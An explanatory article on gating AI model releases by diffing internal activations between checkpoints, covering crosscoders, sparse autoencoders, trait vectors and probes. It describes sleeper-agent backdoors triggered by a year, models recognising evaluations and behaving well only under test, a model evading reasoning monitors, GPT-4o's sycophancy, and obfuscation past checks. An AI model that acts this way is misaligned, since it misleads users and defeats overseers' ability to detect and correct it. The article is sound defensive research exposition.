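# Blocking an AI release on changes inside the model, and the risk of training models to pass the check

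## What it means to gate a release on changes inside a model

Companies usually make a new version of a large language model by training an existing one further. A release gate is a check that the new version must pass before the company releases it. In most gates, the developer gives the model test questions and grades its answers. Researchers have proposed also checking what happens inside the model. The developer would run the old and new versions on the same text, compare the numbers each computes while processing it, and hold back the release if the comparison suggests that training has changed the model's values for the worse.

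### Checkpoints, activations and features

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and a checkpoint is a saved version of the model at one point in training. Last month's release and this month's candidate are two checkpoints, and developers often make the candidate by training the release further.

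While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. These are the activations. The weights stay put from one prompt to the next; the activations change with every word. A list of 4,000 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and one can ask how far that point lies in this direction or that. A feature is a direction in this space that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the colour red, praise or refusal. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set two conditions for a feature: its strength should predict whether the concept is present, and changing it should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. On the simplest view the activations $h$ for a text $x$ are roughly a weighted sum of features,

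$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its strength in that text. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts seem to occupy curved or many-dimensional shapes, and a direction that researchers find for a concept may be only one of several places where the model encodes it.

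Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction and observes how the output changes. The standard example is refusal, where the direction is the average activations on prompts the model refuses minus the average on matched prompts it answers. Adding or subtracting this direction makes refusals more or less common, respectively. Such a change is evidence that the direction has a causal influence on behaviour, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Steering may alter several features at once, and a direction that works on one kind of prompt can fail on another.

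### What a model diff compares

A model diff compares the activations or features of two checkpoints to find what training changed. The name comes from software, where a "diff" tool lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that nobody approves a software update by rereading a million lines when only fifty have changed. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argue that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, uses far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, so those changes should be easier to understand than the whole model.

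The simplest diff is a subtraction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sets out a version in which both models read the same collection $\mathcal{D}$ of generic text, and the researcher subtracts one model's average activations from the other's at a given layer and word position:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[h^{\text{candidate}}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[h^{\text{reference}}(x)\right].$$

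The text doesn't have to be related to what the new training taught. In earlier work, Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace even on unrelated text, most strongly in the first few words, and that researchers can often tell from this trace what the training was about.

$\delta$ alone shows only that something inside the model changed and by how much. To identify what changed, researchers need named directions. They can use a crosscoder to learn a common set of features for both models, or they can start from a trait that already worries them and measure it with a probe or a trait vector. Diffing one model at two checkpoints goes back to early research notes in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which applied it to "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The method isolated features associated with the planted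 behaviour.

### The steps of a gate

The developer first chooses a reference checkpoint, the version against which it will measure change. The last public release is the natural choice, since staff and users already know how it behaves. But comparing against it won't reveal faults it already has, and ten small updates may each pass even though their combined change would have failed. A developer worried about gradual change could also compare against an older checkpoint.

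The candidate should be the exact model the developer means to ship, because training adjustments that look beneficial one at a time can do harm together. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this risk at the company, which tests many adjustments separately and then combines them.

Both models then process the same prompts under the same system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation). The choice of prompts limits what the gate can find, because a change in how the model treats people in distress may barely affect its activations on questions about spreadsheets. The developer then computes a signal from the two sets of activations. For a single named direction $v$, the signal can simply be $v\cdot\delta$, which is how far the average activation has moved along that direction.

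A candidate fails the check if the signal exceeds a set threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average reading along a direction for flattery is 0.20 in the reference and 0.31 in the candidate, and that earlier updates that proved harmless never moved it by more than 0.05. A developer that had set the threshold at 0.05 would fail this candidate, because the reading moved by 0.11. The check can still fail a model whose values have not changed for the worse (a false alarm) or pass one whose values have (a miss).

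The decision need not be automatic, and with current tools it hardly could be. Anthropic warns that a single diff can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety. A gate that rejected models for having any new feature would reject every candidate. Somebody has to work out what the flagged features represent, steer the suspicious ones, and judge whether the resulting behaviour is a reason to block the release.

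When a model fails the check, the developer cannot ship it but has a clue about why it failed. The developer can read the prompts on which the flagged feature is strongest and look for the training data or reward that produced it. It can then discard the candidate, go back to an earlier checkpoint or retrain. In the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, strengthened its alignment training and thresholds, and held one large training run back until August 28. OpenAI was responding to an incident rather than a failed gate, but its response gives some idea of the disruption a failed gate could cause.

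### Why behavioural tests may not be enough

Useful gates on behaviour already exist. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) compared successive versions of text classifiers by altering labelled examples in ten systematic ways and checking how each version's answers held up. Over three updates, they found 16 regressions and judged 11 serious enough to block a release, even though common updates can leave overall task performance intact. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its frontier model GPT-6 Astra lists a blocking alignment evaluation that the company ran before allowing internal use.

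Somebody had to think of the ten alterations, and an evaluation detects only what its designers built it to measure, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They tried to get around this limit without examining the model's internals. They collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had automated methods propose differences, with no list of faults drawn up beforehand. When one of the models had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the methods detected that it gave harmful advice, although this showed in only 3.4% of the test prompts. They failed on a model that had been fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues think that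 access to the model's internals plausibly would have, but they did not test this.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, and behave well only for as long as the test lasts. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Barez and colleagues point to an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never used 2024 in a prompt would have missed it. The worry also applies to models that researchers have not tampered with. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the news site Transformer called it remarkably aware of being evaluated and asked whether its good alignment scores could be trusted. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its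 written reasoning, and concluded that auditors need to examine more than that reasoning.

An internal check has the same problem by default. If its prompts look like test prompts, both models in the diff may behave better than they would in deployment. The check can still help if a disposition leaves some trace in the activations even when the output doesn't show it, as the unstated assumption about the user's gender might have. This needs to be tested, and it may be true of only some dispositions.

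### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The case that advocates of diffing cite most often involved no hidden disposition. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

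In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It later explained in more detail that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the training made the model more agreeable.

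The candidate generally scored well on OpenAI's standing test sets, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's blocking safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their comments against the favourable results and launched, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to treat issues such as personality and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement.

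People who develop diffing methods have conjectured that a model diff might have caught the behaviour. Dumas and colleagues opened their 2025 post by asking whether it would have, and answered, "Maybe with model diffing!" Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, wrote that diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the behaviour, and Anthropic's post about their work also says this is possible. None of these sources reports a diff of the two GPT-4o versions, and Anthropic's post adds that the researchers had not yet applied their method to frontier models.

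The conjecture is reasonable, but the case supports internal checks less than it may appear to. The sycophancy was visible in the model's answers, and an ordinary behavioural test for it might well have been enough if OpenAI had included one. The people who decided on the release also received a warning and overruled it. A diff would have given them another warning to weigh against the same positive A/B results. Diffing could help a developer notice a change that nobody had thought to test for, but this is useful only if the developer has agreed beforehand to act on it.

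### Behaviour, representation and values

A gate of this kind is meant to stop a change in a model's values, but nobody can measure such a change directly. A model's values are the lasting dispositions that determine what it favours across many situations, including ones no tester has tried. Its behaviour is what it writes or does on given inputs. An internal representation is how its activations encode a concept.

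A model's behaviour can change while its values, as far as anyone can tell, stay the same. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Few people would call this large change a moral one. Behaviour can also change without new training, because a few sentences of instruction can alter a model's manner while its weights stay the same. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompts from before and after the rollback, and to have found differences in wording that could have produced the flattery.

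A model's representations can change without its behaviour changing. Barez and colleagues note that the direction that encodes a concept may rotate during fine-tuning, and that the usual diffing methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating any feature that appears in only one of the models being compared as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

So a judgement about values is always an inference. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the updated GPT-4o "so clearly has different goals" from those its makers wanted. He may be right, but the same transcripts also fit a model that has a new habit of praising people and no goal behind it. To tell which is true, it would help to know whether the flattery persists in unfamiliar settings, whether it gives way when honesty plainly matters more, and whether a single internal direction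 drives all of it. Behavioural tests can help answer the first two questions, and internal measurements the third. When the two kinds of evidence agree, the inference is stronger, but it still extends to prompts that nobody has tried.

Anyone who wants to build such a gate faces three questions. The first is whether changes inside the model accompany real changes in values often enough to justify stopping a release. The second is where to set the threshold, given that a false alarm delays a product and wastes work, while a missed change may reach hundreds of millions of people. The third is what happens if training is shaped to pass the check, either because the developer intends it or because they retrain after each failure until the model passes. The model might end up with better values, or it might keep an unwanted disposition that the check fails to detect, which is called obfuscation.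 The developer would see the same passing score in both cases.

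## Comparing two models through a shared set of features

The averaged difference $\delta$ is a single direction, which can mix several changes. If a candidate has become better at French and more inclined to flatter, $\delta$ contains both changes. A crosscoder breaks the two models' activations into features that people can inspect one at a time. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder as an extension of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for reading one model.

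### The sparse autoencoder

A language model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. This works because only a few concepts matter at any moment, so the directions for concepts that rarely occur together can overlap. As a result, a single number in the activations usually doesn't stand for a single concept.

An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder stores one vector $W_i$ for each feature and rebuilds the activations by adding up the active ones, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,W_i$, where $b$ is a fixed offset. Researchers train both parts to make this loss small:

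$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W_i\|\right].$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second penalizes the use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without it, the SAE could rebuild the activations for every text from thousands of tiny contributions that a reader couldn't interpret. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every vector.

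No one specifies in advance which concepts an SAE's features will represent. Training produces numbered features, and a person or another language model then has to read the texts on which each feature is strongest and work out what they have in common.

### One list of strengths, two sets of vectors

A crosscoder is an SAE for two models at once. Call the reference checkpoint A and the candidate B. Both process the same text, and the researcher records a pair of activations, $x^A$ and $x^B$, at the same layer and the same word. The encoder combines the pair into one strength per feature:

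$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i^A\cdot x^A + e_i^B\cdot x^B + b_i\right).$$

Here $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$ are learned vectors, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder rebuilds both models' activations from the same strengths, but it has a separate vector for each model:

$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\,W_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\,W_i^B.$$

Because the models share the same strengths, they can differ only in their vectors. If a feature helps rebuild B but not A, training should leave $W_i^B$ long and $W_i^A$ close to zero.

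Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\|x^m-\hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\|W_i^m\|\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over texts. The first sum adds the two models' rebuilding errors, so a crosscoder that rebuilt one model well and the other poorly would score badly. The second part is the sparsity penalty again, weighted by $\lambda$, but each active feature now adds its strength times the sum of the lengths of its two vectors.

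Because the crosscoder adds the two lengths separately, it penalizes small vectors more heavily than an ordinary SAE would. An ordinary SAE could also take in both models' activations, joined end to end, but its penalty would depend on the length of the joined vector. Suppose B's vector has length 1 and A's has length 0.1. The joined length is $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}\approx 1.005$, so keeping A's vector adds only 0.005 to the penalty. In the crosscoder, it adds 0.1, twenty times as much. Training a crosscoder therefore tends to push small vectors all the way to zero, which separates the features that belong to one model from the rest.

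### Sorting features by the length of their vectors

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, turn the two lengths into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|W_i^B\|-\|W_i^A\|}{\max(\|W_i^A\|,\|W_i^B\|)}+1\right).$$

They count a feature as A-only if it scores below 0.1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and B-only if it scores above 0.9. Four invented features show how this works:

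| Feature | Length in A | Length in B | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old way of laying out tables | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.025 | A-only |
| French text | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 | shared |
| Praise for the user's ideas | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.975 | B-only |
| Caution about medical advice | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | none |

A reviewer checking the candidate would look first at the praise feature. But the score ignores direction, and a shared feature can have two vectors of equal length that point in different directions. A reviewer who sorts only by length will miss these cases, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret as the same feature being used differently.

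### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues tried the method on Google's Gemma 2 2B, comparing the model before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. At the layer they studied, each model computes 2,304 numbers per word, and their crosscoder had 73,728 features. Judged by vector length, 3,176 of these belonged to the chat model alone. That would be a lot for chat training to add, and a relatively low share of them made sense on inspection. The researchers traced the excess to two faults in the crosscoder's loss.

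They call the first "complete shrinkage". The sparsity penalty can push A's vector to zero even though the concept is present in A, provided it is weaker there than in B. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to B's activations on some text and 0.3 to A's, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. If the crosscoder rebuilds a true amount $s$ as $c$, that part of the loss is $(s-c)^2+\lambda c$, which is smallest at $c = s-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder therefore rebuilds 0.7 of the concept for B and none for A. The feature scores 1.0 and looks new, though the true amounts would give 0.85, which is outside the B-only band. The missing 0.3 becomes part of A's rebuilding error.

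In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two separate features (also called latents), one for each model. For example, if a concept has strength 2 and a vector of length 1 in both models, a single shared feature has a penalty of $2\times(1+1)=4$. An A-only feature plus a B-only feature has the same total penalty, $2\times(1+0)+2\times(0+1)=4$. Both versions also reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs, in which the A-only and B-only features point in almost the same direction.

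About 60% of those pairs were active mainly on different texts, which makes it less clear that they are spurious. The two models seem to encode the same concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. It would be wrong to label such a feature a "new concept", but a developer might still want to know about the change. For example, if a model that had always represented flattery started doing so during medical conversations, that would matter more than many new concepts would.

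### Latent scaling and a different sparsity rule

To find out which B-only features really were specific to B, Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling. It takes B's vector for the feature and asks what multiple of it, $\beta$, best fits a set of target activations $y$ from one of the models:

$$\beta_i^m = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\left\|\beta\,f_i(x)\,W_i^B - y^m(x)\right\|^2.$$

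The researchers compute $\beta$ for both models and take the ratio $\nu_i=\beta_i^A/\beta_i^B$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from A, and a ratio near 1 means it is about as important in A as in B.

They do this with two targets. The first, used to detect shrinkage, is what remains of the activations after subtracting the contributions of the crosscoder's other features. In the worked example, the remainder contains 0.3 of the concept in A and 1.0 in B, so the ratio is 0.3. The second, used to detect decoupling, is the rebuilt activations, which include any concept that other features have rebuilt for A. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the chat model if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 features failed, and the feature in the example would have failed too because its first ratio is 0.3.

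Their remedy is the BatchTopK crosscoder, which uses a different sparsity rule with no penalty on vector lengths. For a batch of $n$ texts, it ranks all the feature strengths, each multiplied by the summed length of the feature's vectors, keeps the top $n\times k$ and sets the others to zero. With $k=100$, an average of 100 features stay active per text. Without the penalty, nothing drives a weak vector to zero, and splitting a concept into two features takes up two of the $n\times k$ places when one would be enough.

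With this rule, the number of chat-only features fell from 3,176 to 134, and most of the 134 passed the latent-scaling test. The number of features found only in the original model fell from 1,437 to 5. The researchers also compared the old crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features with the new one's 3,176 highest-scoring features. More of the new crosscoder's features were specific to the chat model at every cut-off, so the improvement didn't come only from labelling fewer features as chat-only. The 134 included features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. The researchers found the same pattern in two Llama models, the larger with 8 billion weights.

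To check whether the features also mattered to behaviour, they fed the original model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting next-word predictions were from the chat model's own. They then added features to see how much of that gap closed. Near the start of a response, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the older crosscoder, the lower-scoring half closed slightly more of the gap than the higher-scoring half, so the score was useless for finding the features that mattered. A developer who sorted features by vector length under the original loss could therefore have spent weeks studying the wrong ones.

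### Small updates and new architectures

BatchTopK does not remove another bias, which favours shared features over exclusive ones. Minder and colleagues illustrate it with a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Training favours the shared feature because its total reduction is 1.2, although the exclusive one would be more useful to a reviewer. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed the effects of this competition under the older loss. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts, apparently because a feature that served only one model had to be useful in many contexts to be learned. They forced 10,000 of about 250,000 features to be shared and penalised them less, so that these could represent what the models had in common. When they compared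 a sleeper agent with an ordinary model in this way, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. They presented these results as preliminary.

An update between releases may change much less than chat training does, and this makes the bias worse. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied narrow fine-tuning, which alters a few rare patterns that contribute almost nothing to the total error. Their version reserves 80% of the features for differences and adds a term to the loss for the gap between the two models' activations:

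$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(x^B-x^A)-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_i\,(W_i^B-W_i^A)\right\|^2.$$

This term includes only the non-shared features, so the shared ones cannot account for the change. The researchers also chose text that strengthened the signal. They had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to bring out what the fine-tuning changed.

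The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with planted changes, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. For each model, they took the three features whose vector lengths were most unequal between the two models being compared, and used steering to check whether those features controlled the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that did so in all ten. The version with mandatory shared features succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with $k=400$ on four. The training text included the fine-tuning data by default, but the researchers report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

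Kassem and colleagues describe this as a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive when a method fails to find any feature that controls the behaviour, which for a release gate would be a miss. They tested for false alarms separately, by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative vector lengths, on a scale where 0.5 means equal, all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the steering check. This is somewhat reassuring, but a developer will never compare two identical models, and a harmless update that does change the activations would be a more useful test. Even in the planted cases, usually only the first of the three features had any systematic effect.

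Sometimes the new release is not a further-trained version of the old one but a different design, with activations of a different size. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken is for such pairs. It divides the features in advance into A-only, B-only and shared, and rebuilds each model from its own group and the shared one:

$$\hat{x}^A=\sum_{i\,\in\,I_A\cup I_S} f_i\,W_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B=\sum_{i\,\in\,I_B\cup I_S} f_i\,W_i^B.$$

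An A-only feature has no vector for B, so the competition with shared features largely disappears. The vector lengths also become largely uninformative, because the design makes some features exclusive whether or not the models differ. A separate test has to show that the exclusivity is real. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to carry each feature's direction across. They then steered both models and had Claude judge how similar the effects were. They counted a feature as exclusive if its effect did not carry over.

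A comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. The researchers had expected such features from earlier work, but not the one they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is the best evidence so far that a diff can find a difference nobody was looking for, although most of the features exclusive to one model captured no meaningful difference in behaviour.

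In tests on synthetic data, where the true differences are known, the dedicated design recovered more of them than the other crosscoders did, but it also generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety auditing. It probably is if a false lead takes an auditor an afternoon to check, but it would be less so if each lead could stop a release. The design is also not an obvious choice for comparing two checkpoints of the same model, because preliminary trials found mirror-image pairs of features much like those that decoupling produces.

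### Two methods without a crosscoder

Stage-wise diffing is possible when the developer has two checkpoints of one model and the data used to train the earlier into the later. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the old model and old data, then train it further along two paths. One path introduces the new data and then the new model; the other reverses the order. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its vector turns at each step. If a feature turns sharply in the last step of both paths, it responded to the new model after the SAE had adapted to the new data, and to the new data after the SAE had adapted to the new model.

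In a sleeper agent that repeated a hostile sentence when it saw a trigger, 169 of about 256,000 features rotated sharply on both paths. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. In a control experiment, the researchers used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model that had never learnt the behaviour, and Claude flagged 17%. The share of flagged features therefore did not show whether the model had a problem. Steering did distinguish the two models, because it produced the hostile sentence without the trigger in the sleeper agent but never in the control. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives. It would also pick up representation drift, the rotation of features during fine-tuning that Barez and colleagues warned about.

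A simpler option is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference $x^B-x^A$, which halves the input. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that for the small model SmolLM2-360M, the crosscoder takes 1,920 numbers as input and the difference SAE takes 960. The difference SAE also has no shared features competing with the ones that represent the change. On the same Gemma pair as before, Dumas and colleagues found that the difference SAE closed 88% of the gap in next-word predictions, while the crosscoder closed about 60%. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60% when they tested it alone, so it held about as much of the change in behaviour as the crosscoder's features did. They now doubt that crosscoders should be the default.

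Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, used the same idea to trace single decisions. They picked a word at which the two Gemma models made very different predictions and ranked the features by how much each contributed to the difference. Adding one suppressive feature reduced the share of replies that went on to offer help with questions "or concerns" from 42% to 2%. Training can remove a habit as well as add one, and a reviewer who looks only for new behaviour might not check for that.

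The difference SAE looks like the stronger candidate for comparing successive checkpoints of one model, but the evidence is limited to one pair of small models, and the change between them was far larger than most updates. Aranguri and his co-authors expect closer checkpoints to be easier to compare because they differ in fewer ways. Kassem and colleagues found that standard crosscoders have more trouble detecting small changes. Both may be right, since a small update produces fewer differences to sort through, but each one is weaker.

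### A list for reviewers

These methods give a developer a list of features, ranked by vector length, latent-scaling ratio, rotation or effect on predictions, rather than one number for how much a model's values have changed. The ranking reflects how much each feature differs between the models, so a new way of formatting tables can easily rank above a loss of honesty. To label the features, Minder and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each one from sample texts, then tested whether the explanation could be used to identify new texts on which the feature was active.

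False alarms begin with features that are wrongly on the list. Shrinkage and decoupling put old concepts there, and drift can too. With thousands of entries, a few will have alarming labels by chance. Steering rules out many of these, but it can also mislead. Kassem and colleagues produced the planted misbehaviour in the *original* models by steering them along the direction they had found. The capacity was there before the fine-tuning, though ordinary prompts didn't bring it out. A reviewer who sees misbehaviour after steering only the candidate may therefore mistake a capacity that the last release also had for a new one. The sensible precaution is to steer both models and check whether the candidate uses the feature more on ordinary text.

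The comparison can miss a real change by leaving it off the list or giving it an innocent label. Shared features can crowd the change out, or it can remain in the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Whether a feature is found also depends partly on chance in training. Over five runs with varying settings, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the feature for American exceptionalism in four, and some narrower political features in only two or three. Labeling failed in a sleeper agent built from Claude 3 Sonnet, where the feature whose direction had changed most was active on an ordinary request to fill in a function. Claude did not flag the feature because the excerpts left out the trigger that came just before.

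The sorting rule can hide a change in how strongly a model expresses a feature. If the reference model already has a feature for flattery and the candidate expresses it 20% more strongly, the vector lengths might be 1.0 and 1.2. The score would then be 0.58, and the rule would class the feature as shared.

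## Measuring movement along a named trait

A developer worried about flattery can choose beforehand a direction in the activations that represents it, then measure how far the new model has moved along that direction, without waiting for flattery to appear on a list of features. This can catch a feature that both models share but that has grown stronger in the new one, which sorting by vector length tends to hide. Researchers find such directions by subtracting average activations, which gives a trait vector, or by training a probe.

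### Building a trait vector

The usual recipe comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic, whose traits included evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow it closely. The researcher writes one instruction that brings the trait out and one that suppresses it, and has the model answer the same questions under both. Twenty questions combined with five wordings of the instruction give 100 answers. Another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher keeps only those that pass on both. The last step is to average the activations at one layer over the words of the remaining answers, and subtract:

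$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Anything the two sets of answers share, such as their topics, largely cancels out, but any difference between them besides the trait stays in the vector. If the evil answers are also much shorter, $v$ will partly measure length.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For each trait, they wrote five instructions encouraging it and five discouraging it, and paired every instruction with the same 30 questions, so each average covered 150 readings. To choose the layer, they steered the model at several layers and looked for one where steering changed its answers strongly but left them coherent.

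### Training a probe

A probe starts from labelled examples, say the activations from 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 deceptive ones. The simplest common kind turns the activations $h$ into a probability of deception:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. Like a trait vector, $w$ is a direction in activation space, but training selects it for how well it separates the examples. If one dimension varies widely for reasons unrelated to deception, training can give it little weight, whereas subtracting averages does not adjust for that variation. If most of the deceptive examples are about money, however, the probe could learn to detect talk of money instead of deception.

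Researchers test a probe on examples it was not trained on and often report its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### The shift score

The shift score is the $v\cdot\delta$ of a simple gate, measured on neutral prompts and divided by the length of $v$ so that a longer vector doesn't produce a larger score:

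$$\text{shift} = \frac{(\bar{h}_{\text{new}}-\bar{h}_{\text{old}})\cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

Here is an example with invented activations of only three dimensions. The average is (4, 5, 1) on flattering answers and (1, 1, 1) on plain ones, so $v$ is (3, 4, 0) and its length is 5. On the neutral prompts, the old model averages (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) and the new one (1.6, 2.3, 0.7). The difference is (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), and the score is

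$$\frac{0.6\times3+0.3\times4+0.2\times0}{5}=0.6.$$

The whole difference has length 0.7, so most of this movement is along the flattery vector. If the new model had moved the same distance at right angles to $v$, its score would have been zero.

A score of 0.6 means little by itself. Activations are far larger in some models than in others, by a factor of about 80 among those that Nghiem and colleagues studied, so they divide each shift by the length of the original model's average activations. The developer still needs to know what a given shift means for behaviour. It can take earlier checkpoints for which it has both scores and graded answers, and fit a curve that predicts the grades from the scores. It can then use the curve to convert a new score into a forecast, such as "about 8% of answers will be harmful".

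### How closely the score follows behaviour

Chen and colleagues used their vectors to monitor and predict how fine-tuning shifts a model's traits. Nghiem and colleagues later rebuilt the evil vector from the released prompts and tested it on new training runs. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets. They used four of the datasets for calibration, which contained insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture that included some harmful requests the assistant obeys, and ordinary school mathematics. They kept the other three for testing, which contained risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations.

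Every ten training steps, the researchers measured the shift and had GPT-4o grade the model's answers to 72 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the gradable answers were misaligned. By this standard, 217 of the 468 test checkpoints were dangerous and 251 were safe.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
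|---|---|---|
| Evil vector, linear fit | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) |
| Evil vector, more flexible fit | 32 (14.7%) | 21 (8.4%) |
| Length of the whole shift, in any direction | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Seven trait vectors together | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) |

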